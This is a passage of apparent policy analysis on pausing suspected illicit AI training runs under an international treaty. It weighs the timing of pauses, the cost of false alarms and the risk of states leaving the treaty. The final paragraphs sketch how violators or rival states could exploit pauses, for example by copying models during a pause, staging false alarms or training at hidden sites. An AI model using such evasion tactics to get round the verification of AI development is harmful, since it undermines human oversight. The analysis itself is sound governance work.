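The run on 16,000 chips leaves 121 days after detection. A 30-day pause extends that to 151 days. That is just enough for a response that takes 150 days because the council takes 82 days to decide and every other stage is fast. If the slow stage is consulting allies instead, the response takes 154 days and comes three days late. If every stage is slow, the response would need 450 extra days, or fifteen pauses in a row. A 29-day run detected on its first day would need three pauses to leave time for the 98-day procedure. Pauses can therefore give a fairly quick procedure enough time, but no innocent state would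 tolerate fifteen of them. They also don't help if the violator has a second site that nobody has found.

If states paused sites at 32% confidence, about two of every three pauses would be at innocent sites. An innocent owner with 100,000 chips would lose 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day pause, worth $144 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A compensation fund could cover that loss, but repeated false alarms might still persuade a government to leave the treaty.

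Suppose the agreement is worth 500 units and each mistaken pause has a 2% chance of ending it. H then rises from 5 to 15, and the confidence needed to order a pause near the end of a run rises from 9% to 23%. If the chance is 10%, H is 55 and the confidence needed is 52%, so one positive check is no longer enough. The agreement would have an 82% chance of surviving ten mistaken pauses at the 2% risk, but only a 35% chance at the 10% risk. A second check before ordering a pause is therefore usually worthwhile, unless the run is about to finish.

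Both violators and rival states could exploit a system of early pauses. A violator might accept a pause and spend the month copying the model and erasing records, so inspectors would need to seal the equipment and watch the network from the first hour. It could also stage suspicious activity at lawful sites until nobody took alarms seriously, then start the real run somewhere else. A country behind in AI might demand pauses at its rival's largest data centers to slow the rival down.

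Negotiators could limit how many pauses each state may request in a year. A violator might then provoke enough false alarms to use up other states' requests before it began training. To make this harder, the treaty could not count a request toward the limit if the pause uncovered a violation or inspectors found that the accused had staged the alarm.
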